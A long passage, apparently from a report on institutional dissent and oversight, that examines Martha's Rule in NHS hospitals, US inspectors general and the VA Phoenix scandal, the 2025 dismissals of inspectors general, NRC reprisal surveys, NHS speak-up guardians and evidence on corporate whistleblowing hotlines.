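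Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 1,930 led to a change in treatment on the ward, such as a scan, antibiotics or oxygen. Another 574 led to what NHS England groups as transfers of care. The remaining 1,832 ended with advice and no change. About 19% of calls of all kinds led to a change in a patient's care in response to deterioration. This is a higher rate of recorded changes than for any of the government dissent channels.

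Fewer patients went to intensive care than official announcements may suggest. The Department of Health and Social Care, using figures to April 2026, described more than 600 transfers as "potentially life-saving". In the March breakdown, only 200 of the 574 transfers were to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, the next level down. Another 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward, and the rest included moves to other hospitals and transfers classed as "other". These could also have saved lives, but a referral is weaker evidence of an emergency.

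NHS England also recorded whether an early warning score, which hospitals calculate from signs such as pulse and temperature, would have triggered a review anyway. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had noted a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. For 1,816 of them, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of these calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. This is good evidence that callers noticed things the score missed.

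In the other 439 cases, the score was high enough to trigger the hospital's normal review. The figures don't show whether that review was late, never happened or failed to reassure the caller. But 82% of these calls led to a change in care, so they may have caught the failure that MERIT found, in which a patient meets the criteria but the right people don't come.

The published figures have several gaps:

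- They count calls, so one patient can appear more than once.
- They don't include how long the second team took to arrive.
- They don't show how many of the patients survived.
- There is no comparison with similar patients whose families did not call, so some doctors might have ordered the same scan an hour later.

Independent research has so far focused on other questions. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, describes a study of three NHS hospital trusts that included a public survey. The study examined what helped or hindered the rule's introduction and what patients, families and staff experienced. According to Healthcare Today, a three-year national research programme began in July 2026.

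Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 26% of calls about deterioration and 21% of hospital care, while those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 15% and 18%. This suggests that the calls do not come mainly from confident, well-off families. It does not show that everyone finds it equally easy to call, since poorer patients may also be sicker or receive worse care. Only 4% of the calls about deterioration concerned patients whose recorded language was not English, but NHS England had no comparison for this figure.

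Staff use Martha's Rule much less than families do. In March 2026 they made 156 calls across 216 reporting sites, less than one per site. Staff may usually be able to get help through normal routes, or they may be reluctant to call another team to a colleague's patient. Reluctance is a plausible explanation in at least some places. More than 800 staff gave evidence to a review of maternity care in Nottingham, published in June 2026, and many described senior clinicians and managers silencing them when they raised safety concerns. The government responded by extending the rule to all maternity and neonatal wards.

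### What false alarms cost

About two thirds of Martha's Rule calls did not concern acute deterioration. NHS England classified 3,340 of these 9,145 calls as other clinical concerns, including 494 about problems with medication and 392 about delayed investigations, so they were not all false alarms. Another 3,360 were about poor communication, such as confusion over when a patient would go home. Sending an intensive care nurse to explain a discharge date is expensive, but the family may have had no one else to ask.

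The load on each hospital is still light, at an average of between five and six calls per site in March 2026. If each call took an hour of the second team's time (an invented figure), hospitals would spend about 5.4 hours for each time a call was followed by treatment or transfer of a deteriorating patient, and 67 hours for each move to intensive or high-dependency care. That is a modest amount of time for an intervention that might save a life. In emergency departments, a pilot at seven trusts produced only 69 calls in about six months, and Healthcare Today reports that it needed no extra clinical staff.

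Bedside monitors have a much worse record. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms they checked, 89% were false. Staff can't investigate an alarm every eight minutes at every bed, so they learn to ignore alarms or turn down the volume, and may then miss a real one.

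People have to decide to phone, which limits the number of calls, but the proportion that are urgent may fall as more people learn about the phone number. National Health Executive reports that 34% of the 10,119 calls up to December 2025 concerned deterioration. Subtracting those from the March totals leaves 879 out of 3,362, or 26%, for the first three months of 2026. The comparison is rough because hospitals can correct their earlier figures, and NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one release with another. If the comparison is right, the second teams were finding about 290 deteriorating patients a month, up from about 220, while also answering many more calls about other things. That is worthwhile as long as the teams can still come quickly.

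The length and cost of a stop matter as much as the number of false alarms. By the earlier rule, a delay is worthwhile when the expected harm it averts exceeds its cost. Suppose stopping a catheter insertion while the doctor washes and starts again uses $50 of staff time. Pronovost and colleagues put the average cost of treating an infection at $45,000. Even ignoring the patient's suffering, the stop is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of infection by 50 ÷ 45,000, or about 0.1 percentage points. At Michigan's original average rate, a catheter left in for five days carried an infection risk of nearly 4%, so correcting the missed step needs to remove only about 3% of that risk. A hospital can safely let any nurse make this decision, because it would lose very little even if the nurse were usually wrong.

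An open-ended halt is harder to justify than a short one. Suppose stopping a process costs $20,000 an hour and would certainly prevent a possible $10 million accident. A one-hour halt is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 0.2%. A week-long halt costs $3.4 million, so the chance has to be above 34%. A manager who doesn't know how long the halt will last may demand enough evidence to justify a week-long halt before allowing any halt at all. The person who raised the concern then has to prove that the work is dangerous, as the engineers worried about Columbia's wing had to.

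Toyota keeps most of its stops short by letting workers call for help before the line stops. When a worker pulls the cord, a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Workers can therefore pull the cord over small doubts without losing any production, and they get used to pulling it before they face a serious one.

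Other workplaces could copy this by letting anyone halt a task for a fixed time, such as an hour, and requiring someone independent of the dispute to decide within that time whether to extend the halt. The time limit restricts the disruption from a mistaken stop, but it also means that if the independent person does not arrive in time, work restarts without anyone having examined the concern. For dangers that could kill someone, it would be safer for the halt to continue until that person has decided, and for the organisation to always have someone on call.

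## Investigators who track fixes and report outside the organisation

A nurse can stop a colleague from inserting a catheter with unwashed hands, but pausing work for an hour won't fix a hospital that falsifies its waiting lists. Somebody has to find out how widespread the practice is, propose a remedy and check months later that managers have adopted it. In the US government, an agency's inspector general does this and also reports to Congress.

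US law provided for 70 federal inspectors general in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress set up most of the system in 1978 because it saw a conflict of interest in letting the people who run a programme control its auditors. Inspectors general hire their own staff, read the agency's records directly and can subpoena documents. The agency's head can block an investigation only in some cases involving national security.

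### From a complaint to a recommendation

An employee usually starts by contacting the inspector general's hotline. Hotline staff may open an inquiry, refer the complaint to the agency's managers or close it. Referral saves investigators' time, but it can send the concern back to the people the employee was trying to bypass.

Few complaints lead to a full inquiry. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the offices and adds up their results. According to its *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, the offices processed 825,027 hotline complaints in the 2025 financial year and closed 15,916 investigations, about one for every 52 complaints. An employee's chances may be better, because the total includes complaints from the public and one investigation can cover many complaints.

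The office then chooses what kind of inquiry to run. An investigation looks at a person's conduct, an audit usually covers a whole programme, and an inspection tends to cover one site or one part of a programme. The NRC's inspector general, for example, audited the agency's dissent programme in 2000. The type of inquiry affects what can change, since an investigation may end with a manager losing their job while the procedure that caused the danger stays in place.

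Managers normally see a draft of an audit and respond in writing, stating whether they accept each recommendation and when they will carry it out. Most inspectors general must post a recommendation online within three days of sending the final version to the agency. A 1994 law gives the agency six months to make a formal decision on each audit recommendation and 12 months from the report to finish the work. Agencies don't always meet these deadlines. CIGIE describes an audit in which the Agriculture Department's inspector general found $548 million in grant spending without adequate supporting evidence. The office made four recommendations and had reached a decision with managers on two of them.

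Inspectors general can recommend changes, such as closing a ward or postponing a launch, but can't order them. This limit makes sense because an inspector who ran part of a programme would later have to audit their own decisions. Inspectors general can still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, and agencies took 3,091 personnel actions in response to their findings in 2025.

Publicity and Congress provide the pressure instead. Most inspectors general send the agency's head a report on their work every six months. The head must pass it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not alter it. The current text of the law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the report to list reviews that the agency has not commented on within 60 days and recommendations it has not carried out. The inspector general must also report any significant management decision they disagree with. A manager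 who rejects a fix therefore has to expect members of Congress to read about it.

When inspectors general find "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, they must report them to the agency's head immediately rather than wait for their next six-monthly report. The head then has seven days to send the inspector general's report to Congress unaltered. In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency used one of these seven-day letters because the agency's chief of staff was refusing to co-operate with an audit and an investigation. The letter ensures that Congress learns of a problem quickly, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

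### What closure rates leave out

A tracked recommendation is a proposed fix that has a named owner and a deadline and stays on a public or formal list until somebody closes it. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General made 353 recommendations in the six months to September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025).

The inspectors general's public list recently included 12,413 open recommendations from across the government. About 3,000 were less than a year old, 6,000 were one to five years old, and 2,000 were older. (These groups don't add up to the total because the list gives ages only in round thousands.) Roughly two thirds had been open longer than the 12 months the 1994 law allows for audit recommendations, although the list also includes recommendations from other kinds of review.

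This list makes agencies look slower than they usually are. Suppose an office makes 1,000 recommendations a year, and managers take one year to carry out 900 of them and ten years to carry out the other 100. At any moment, 900 of the quick ones and 1,000 of the slow ones will be open. Slow cases will make up more than half of the list, even though managers carry out nine in ten recommendations within a year.

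Implementation rates have the opposite problem, because they give an easy fix the same weight as a hard one. Suppose an inspector general makes 100 recommendations to a group of hospitals. Eighty are for new policies or training and would together prevent a fifth of the avoidable harm. The other 20 are for more staff or new equipment and would prevent the remaining four fifths. If managers carry out 95% of the easy recommendations and 20% of the hard ones, the overall rate is 80%, but the changes prevent only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 35% of the harm. If the inspector general stopped making the hard recommendations, the rate would rise to 95%, but the share of harm prevented would fall to 19%.

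The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress from outside the executive branch, publishes the share of its recommendations that agencies implement. Like the inspectors general, it can't order anyone to act. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1 (2026). GAO switched from a four-year to a five-year measure in the 2025 financial year, and the extra year can't lower the rate. The inspectors general's list of open recommendations can't be used to calculate a comparable rate, because it leaves out those that agencies have already carried out.

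A good average can also hide a lack of progress on the most important recommendations. Legis1 reports that NASA had 46 open GAO recommendations in August 2026 and had made no progress in a year on the four that GAO had made priorities, which included managing cybersecurity risks.

Counting partial fixes can also raise the figure. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives a success rate of about 77% for its work on duplicated government programmes as well, but this counts proposals that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed". Of 2,148 proposals since 2011, they had fully addressed 1,538 (72%) and partially addressed another 124. Partly fixing a duplicated programme may still save some money, but partly fixing a reactor's cooling system may do nothing to prevent an accident.

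The money that inspectors general report saving is partly an estimate. CIGIE puts the total for 2025 at $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent on the offices. Of this, $45 billion is what agencies might save by following audit recommendations. The other $20.6 billion comes from investigations and includes money that people still owe. Without the audit estimate, the return falls to about $5 for every dollar. CIGIE describes the savings as "potential", but MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported the previous year's $71.1 billion as money that inspectors general had saved.

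None of these totals measures safety. POGO has criticised the required statistics for counting outputs, such as the value of disallowed spending, instead of what changed as a result. It has also pointed out that when inspectors general review each other's offices, they check compliance with professional standards, not effectiveness.

### Disclosures that an agency must answer

Federal employees have a separate route through the Office of Special Counsel, which accepts evidence of the serious problems that whistleblower law covers, including specific dangers to the public. The office has 45 days to decide whether the disclosure is substantially likely to be true. If so, it sends the disclosure to the head of the agency, who must investigate and report back within 60 days unless the office agrees to an extension.

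The agency's report must describe the evidence, how investigators gathered it, any violation they found and what the agency will do. The whistleblower may then comment on it, which is valuable because they may know of records or witnesses the investigators missed. The Special Counsel decides whether the agency's findings appear reasonable, then sends the report and the comments to the president and the relevant committees of Congress.

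Unlike an inspector general's hotline, this route guarantees an answer, but the agency investigates itself and the Special Counsel can't order a remedy. In June 2014 Carolyn Lerner, then Special Counsel, wrote to President Obama that the medical inspector at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, repeatedly confirmed what whistleblowers had reported but denied that it had affected patients. She called this a "harmless error" defence. One patient at a psychiatric facility in Brockton, Massachusetts, had waited eight years for a full psychiatric evaluation.

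The acting secretary ordered a review of the medical inspector's office, and the office's head retired about a week after the letter. A Special Counsel who reads many such reports can spot a pattern that no single whistleblower would see. But Lerner was writing during a national scandal over another of the department's hospitals, and the letter might have achieved less without it.

### The waiting lists in Phoenix

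The VA wanted new patients to see a doctor within 14 days, and waiting times counted towards managers' bonuses. At its hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, staff left many patients off the official electronic list, so that their waits did not appear in the figures.

Katherine Mitchell, an emergency doctor at the hospital, had warned managers about dangerous understaffing. Sam Foote, another doctor there, wrote to the department's inspector general about the hidden waits in October 2013, and investigators visited in December. Foote retired that month and, seeing no sign of change, took the story to a journalist and the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs.

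| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Foote writes to the inspector general | Investigators visit Phoenix in December |
| 9 April 2014 | The House committee's chairman makes the allegations public | The inspector general widens the inquiry |
| 23 April 2014 | CNN reports on a secret waiting list | The hospital's director goes on leave on 1 May |
| 28 May 2014 | The inspector general publishes early findings | The VA contacts 1,700 patients, and its secretary resigns |
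| August 2014 | President Obama signs a law that Congress passed in July, and the inspector general publishes a final report | The VA gets about $16 billion and accepts 24 recommendations |

The internal complaints did not visibly change the waiting lists, but they gave everyone else the facts. Foote's letter to the inspector general did start an inquiry. According to its final report, the office expanded the work after the April hearing, at the request of the secretary and the committee's chairman. Attention from Congress therefore made the inquiry much larger. The press probably hastened the senior departures, since the director went on leave eight days after CNN's report, before the inspector general had published anything.

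The inspector general gave the VA evidence it could not dismiss. Investigators checked a sample of 226 patients and found they had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary care appointment, whereas the hospital had reported 24. They also found 1,700 waiting patients who were not on the official list, and recommended that the VA arrange their care immediately. The VA contacted all of them within weeks. Of all the changes, this is most clearly due to the inspector general, because the VA could not have contacted those patients until someone had identified them.

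The inquiry also corrected the committee chairman's claim that as many as 40 patients might have died while waiting. Investigators examined 3,409 cases and found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not conclusively say that the delays had caused the deaths. Members of Congress complained that this caveat was missing from the draft the VA had seen. Richard Griffin, the acting inspector general, replied that his own staff had added it for clarity. An agency's right to comment on a draft helps catch errors, but it also makes any later softening of the report look suspicious.

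The Phoenix case suggests that recommendations alone are not enough. The inspector general's office had published 18 reports on scheduling problems and long waits since 2005, and the practice had continued. In 2014 the same kind of finding came with a public scandal, angry members of Congress and a list of patients to call. Congress could also pay for more doctors and for care at private hospitals, which no inspector general can do. The inspector general was still auditing waiting times at other VA hospitals in 2017.

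### Whether an acting inspector general is weaker

Griffin's office published findings that helped to force out the VA secretary, even though he was only the acting inspector general and the permanent post had been vacant since the start of 2014. The official who sent the Environmental Protection Agency's seven-day letter was also an acting inspector general. Both cases bear on a long-running argument about vacancies, in which critics say that an acting inspector general can't set a long-term strategy and may go easy on the agency's leaders in the hope of getting the permanent job.

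The VA office had serious failings too. In March 2014 it closed an inquiry into opioid prescribing at a hospital in Tomah, Wisconsin, without publishing its findings. A patient there died that August from a mixture of drugs. In 2015 a newspaper found that the office had withheld the results of 140 healthcare inquiries since 2006. It had a permanent inspector general for most of that time, so a vacancy can't explain all of the secrecy.

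Research has not settled whether oversight weakens when an acting inspector general fills a vacancy. The Congressional Research Service describes a GAO survey in which some permanent inspectors general and their employees said acting ones are no less independent because they have the same legal powers, follow the same standards and usually come from the office's career staff. The reasons are sensible, but people are poor judges of their own independence, and the survey measured opinions, not whether agencies fixed fewer problems during a vacancy. A better test would track similar recommendations from the same office before, during and after a vacancy.

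Evidence on appointments is just as thin. The president appoints 35 of the 70 inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other 35. In 2009 Gary Kepplinger, then GAO's general counsel, told Congress that an inspector general is more independent the further removed the appointing official is from the agency. Others feared that presidential appointment would make the job political. Both arguments are plausible, because presidential appointment gives an inspector general more protection from the agency's head but less from the White House.

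### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, while the advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington counts 17. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) counts 11 out of 13 at Cabinet departments.

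Congress had tried to prevent this with a law passed in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term. The law required a president to give 30 days' notice and, as Law&Crime reports, "detailed and case-specific reasons". Trump gave neither, and when asked about the dismissals, he said that some people thought some of the inspectors were unfair or were not doing their jobs.

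Eight of them sued. Justice Department lawyers argued that the president could remove them at any time, because the law puts the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power of removal. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". If she had reinstated them, the president could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

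The judge's reasoning shows that the notice rule could delay a dismissal and make it more embarrassing, but could not stop a president willing to accept the embarrassment. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare arguments on the remaining claims, which include back pay. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the *Slaughter* decision affects what Congress can do to protect inspectors general.

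The Office of Special Counsel was vulnerable too. In February 2025 Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger. Dellinger sued but dropped the case in March after an appeals court allowed the removal to take effect.

By the end of 2025, 55% of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026). Most of the new inspectors general the Senate confirmed had held other jobs in the administration. At the VA, Trump had dismissed Michael Missal, who took over the office two years after the Phoenix scandal. His replacement, Cheryl Mason, had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, as Katz and Alms also report in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (2026). A former adviser can still run an honest inquiry, but a doctor with a complaint like Foote's would now have to take it to someone who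 recently worked for the secretary.

The White House budget office also withheld CIGIE's funding from the start of October 2025, which effectively closed the council for more than a month. The websites of several inspectors general went offline, along with the online forms that employees could have used to report waste, fraud and abuse.

The offices have since produced less. The Partnership for Public Service found that in the six months to March 2026, those in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports on average than in the same months of earlier years. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The Partnership sees little reason to think that the number of reports fell because the offices are writing more ambitious ones.

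A government shutdown, which took up 43 of the 182 days in that half-year, may explain part of the fall. The Partnership allows for the shutdown when it discusses late reports, but the lost working days probably reduced the number of reports too. The shutdown doesn't easily explain why the three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. The Treasury's office lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer of these reports, the Education Department's lost 28% and issued 54% fewer, and the housing department's lost 25% and issued 59% fewer. Three offices are too few to prove a link, but investigations are mostly optional work, and an office short of staff is likely to drop them first.

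Some oversight continued after the dismissals. Offices issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in the 2025 financial year, most of them after the dismissals, and career staff kept their legal powers. But a count of reports can't show whether an office avoided the subjects most likely to anger the president.

Some inspectors general have stronger protection against removal. Where a board or commission runs the agency, two thirds of its members must agree to the removal in writing. Removing the Postal Service's inspector general requires a cause, such as neglect of duty, and the written agreement of at least seven of its nine governors and three members of a separate regulatory commission. Requiring several people to agree on a stated cause stops one angry leader from removing an inspector general alone. Such rules still allow the removal of someone incompetent, but they make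 it harder, as some observers object. Anyone designing an internal auditor for an AI company would face the same trade-off, and would also have to decide who controls the auditor's budget.

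## What anonymity and protection from retaliation change

Rules that make an inspector general hard to remove protect the person who investigates a concern. Most organisations also promise to protect the person who raises it from retaliation (also called reprisal), meaning harm to someone's job, duties or standing because they spoke up. This protection does not guarantee that the concern will be heeded. A manager can obey every rule against retaliation and still go ahead with a launch that an engineer warned against.

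Besides bringing out more concerns, protection could affect decisions in two ways. An employee who feels safe can sign a memo, answer questions about it and appeal, while a frightened one may only hint at the problem. A manager who can't transfer an objector has to keep hearing the objection. Both effects are plausible, but most of the research measures only whether people speak up.

### How many nuclear staff would refuse to object

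In January 2018 the NRC's Office of Enforcement finished a study of reprisal against the agency's own staff. The agency released it that June, with some figures blacked out, in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Much of the study relies on a 2015 survey by the NRC's inspector general, which 2,561 of 3,670 employees (70%) answered.

The 2015 survey found that about 62% of respondents would use the NRC's dissent processes, while 13% would refuse to use a non-concurrence and 16% a differing professional opinion. The rest were unsure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reverses this result, stating that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, when about 15% were unwilling. The same advocacy group had described earlier surveys correctly in *Chillin'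 at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), which states that a steady 15% would not use the programme.

Of the people who would refuse, 82% (about 12% of all respondents) said they feared negative consequences. If the NRC could remove that fear, the share willing to object might rise from 62% to 74%, an increase of about a fifth. The 23% who were unsure were not asked for their reasons. If they became willing too, the increase would be a little over half. Even then, the number of changed decisions would rise by no more than that proportion unless reviewers also upheld a larger share of objections. Being willing to object also doesn't mean that someone will file, and NRC staff file only a few differing professional opinions a year.

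Some people don't object because they expect their objection to fail. Harrison concluded from interviews that staff were less likely to object if they viewed the objection processes negatively, and that a main cause of this view was a belief that the processes did not work. People who had filed objections complained mostly about effectiveness, while the officials who ruled on them complained mostly about how much staff time the processes took. Publicising a few decisions that changed after an objection might therefore encourage more people to raise concerns than another promise of protection would.

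### What objectors said happened to them

The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had used the two processes, first those whose cases had closed by the end of 2013 and then those whose cases closed between 2014 and 2016. Many believed they had suffered for using them, citing poor performance appraisals, exclusion from work activities and missed chances for career development. Some who had filed differing professional opinions believed that managers had moved them to other jobs for doing so.

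The NRC blacked out the percentages, but somebody leaked the page on differing professional opinions. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, inferred from figures such as 11% and 22% that nine people had answered the first survey. In the second survey, 100% reported a negative consequence, but every figure was 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that all the 2016 responses came from employees who felt excluded and passed over, without mentioning how few there might be. Lochbaum adds that more than one objector privately told him they had reported negative consequences in the survey.

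If the nine people in the first survey were the same nine who told the NRC that management had heard their views, at least one of them felt both heard and punished.

These surveys recorded people's beliefs, which the study did not try to verify. The inspector general had looked for harder evidence in 2010 and found several employees whose performance scores fell in the rating period right after they filed a non-concurrence. The audit could not show that the objections caused the drops. In any year, some employees' scores fall, so a better test would have compared objectors with similar colleagues who had not objected.

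The study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years and could not determine how they ended. It suggested that employees did not complain because they feared nobody would believe them, or that the complaint would go back to the managers they were accusing. The NRC's anti-harassment policy led to an inquiry into each of about 30 complaints a year, but it covered harassment over characteristics such as race, sex or age, not over raising a safety concern.

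The NRC is stricter with the companies it regulates than with itself. When 20% or more of a nuclear site's workers fear retaliation, it has generally treated this as something that may need management's attention. The study estimated that about 20% of NRC employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal.

### How the NRC's managers replied

Victor McCree, then the NRC's executive director for operations, took up seven of the study's nine proposals in June 2018. He left out an annual award for supporting open disagreement and a panel to advise on proposed personnel actions, such as a lower rating for someone who had recently objected. The panel could have caught retaliation before it happened, though several members of the group behind the study thought it unnecessary.

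Progress on the other seven proposals was uneven, and the easiest to carry out were the furthest along. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, by spring 2019 the agency had finished reviewing its dissent processes and scheduled a month of events to promote them. It was still deciding how to investigate claims of retaliation, and it had made the proposed policy against reprisal part of that work.

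The next staff survey took place in February 2020, and 2,132 of 2,802 employees replied. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), scores had fallen significantly since 2015 in nine of 12 comparable categories. Scores for the dissent processes were among those that fell least. Among the safety questions, the largest falls since 2012 were in confidence that managers properly resolved the safety issues staff reported, and in the belief that the NRC's culture encouraged people to raise them. The agency was shrinking and reorganising at the time, so the survey is not a fair test of the 2018 changes. But managers who looked only at opinions of the dissent processes would have missed the loss of confidence in how reported issues were resolved.

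### Remedies that leave the decision alone

Even when an investigation confirms retaliation, the remedy usually addresses the objector's career. POGO describes two such cases at the State Department. In one, Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, had criticised the Australian government through the Dissent Channel. In 1978 a board that hears employment disputes found that an ambassador had retaliated against him. The board removed several poor ratings from his file, but the ambassador received no penalty and stayed in the post for another three years.

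In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the U.S. ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the State Department's Dissent Channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional IRA. The department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded Smith, but she kept her job. The finding came more than two years after the dissent, too late to affect the visa decision.

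Subtler retaliation is hard to prove. The foreign service dismisses officers who don't win promotion, so a slightly cool appraisal can seriously damage a career without looking like a punishment. Joseph Cassidy, whose memo on Iraq changed nothing, later advised a colleague not to use the channel unless her concern was "the issue of her career". Someone who can risk objecting only once can't come back with better evidence after a refusal, so fear of retaliation can weaken the case for a concern even after someone has raised it.

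Retaliation doesn't always reduce reporting, however. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* questioned more than 5,000 US employees in December 2017 and found that they were reporting misconduct at a record rate while retaliation had doubled. Retaliation may have risen because more reporting gave managers more people to retaliate against.

### England's speak-up guardians

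The National Health Service in England tries to make speaking up safer by letting staff go to a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian instead of their manager. Guardians help colleagues raise ideas for improvement and anything that gets in the way of good care, such as dangers to patients or bad behaviour. They can support the person who speaks up and pass the concern on, but managers still have to fix the problem.

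Staff have brought more than 30,000 cases to the guardians in a single year. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) describes 2024/25 as the busiest year up to then. The most common theme was inappropriate attitudes and behaviours among colleagues, which came up more often than patient safety. The office also found that confidence that organisations would address concerns was falling.

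People who use the guardians mostly seem satisfied. In 2024/25 the guardians collected 9,369 pieces of feedback, and 80% of respondents said they would speak up again, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data*. That feedback covers less than a third of cases, and people who had a bad experience may have been less likely to respond. Someone might also say they would speak up again because the guardian was kind, even if the understaffing they reported continued.

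The NHS Staff Survey has separate questions on whether staff feel safe speaking up and whether they expect action. More than 760,000 people took part in autumn 2025. The table combines results from the charity Patient Safety Learning and from Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*.

| Type of concern | Feel safe or secure raising it | Confident the organisation would address it | Gap |
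|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |
| Anything that concerns them | 60.3% | 47.6% | 12.7 points |

The first gap means that at least 15.6% of respondents, or more than 100,000 people, would feel secure reporting unsafe practice but are not confident that anyone would deal with it. The true number is higher if some people expect action but wouldn't feel secure reporting. Better protection could do little for people who already feel secure but doubt that anyone would act.

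Both broader measures fell from the previous year, by 1.5 points for feeling safe and 1.9 points for expecting action. The survey measures expectations, not results, so some hospitals may deal with concerns better than their staff think. If so, telling staff what has changed would help make their expectations more accurate.

The National Guardian's Office, the national body that supports the guardians, is closing following recommendations from the Dash Review of England's patient safety bodies. Its *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026) is its last. The office's responsibilities are moving to healthcare providers, and NHS England is combining some functions with its other work on staff views. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, will oversee the arrangements. This gives more responsibility to the organisations that staff complain about. Much will depend on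 whether inspectors check how those organisations responded to concerns, as well as whether they have a guardian.

### Companies that receive more reports

Executives have reason to worry if their company's hotline has received no complaints. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

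*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of the research, argues that a large number of reports does not necessarily mean a company has more problems. It may mean that managers are trying to find problems early. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline systems, the same researchers write that some companies told them the goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

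The link between reports and lawsuits may not be causal. Stubben and Welch, quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, say that companies with weaker governance and internal controls are less likely to use their hotlines actively. Those weaknesses could also lead to lawsuits.

An invented example shows how strongly hotline reports could be linked to fewer lawsuits without preventing any. Suppose 100 companies are well run and 100 are badly run. Each year 10% of the well-run companies and 30% of the badly run ones are sued, regardless of how many hotline reports they receive. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones receive many reports, then 14 of the 100 companies with many reports will be sued (80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3). Of the 100 with few reports, 26 will be sued, nearly twice as many.

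A company could test the effect by promoting its hotline at a randomly chosen half of its sites, then comparing what goes wrong in the two groups. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence that few reports are a bad sign than that more reports will prevent harm. The data came from NAVEX Global, which has a commercial interest in the result. The reports covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which are different from an engineer's doubt about a safety margin.

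A hotline can even do harm if the people it exposes face little punishment. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment with reporting systems in which the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. The paper warns that such systems use up resources and may make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

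### What anonymous reports gain and lose

An anonymous report hides the sender's identity from everyone, while a confidential one reveals it to a few people who promise to keep it secret. Anonymity makes retaliation harder because a manager has to guess who sent the report. In England, 12% of the guardians' cases in 2024/25 were anonymous, and the number of anonymous cases had risen by 45% in a year. Staff may have been more afraid, or more of them may have found a way to report anonymously.

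The person who receives an anonymous report can't call the sender to ask which test they mean, or tell whether the sender designed the part or heard about it secondhand. An anonymous expert therefore loses the benefit of their reputation and role, both of which made people more likely to heed bad news in the deaf effect experiments.

Technical disputes suffer most from anonymity, because the two sides need to argue over assumptions and calculations. According to Harrison, the NRC accepts anonymous differing professional opinions but considers confidentiality impractical for non-concurrences. An employee who refuses to agree with a draft is on a short list of named reviewers, and colleagues would soon work out who objected. The ordinary inspection report that Lochbaum gives as an example had ten reviewers.

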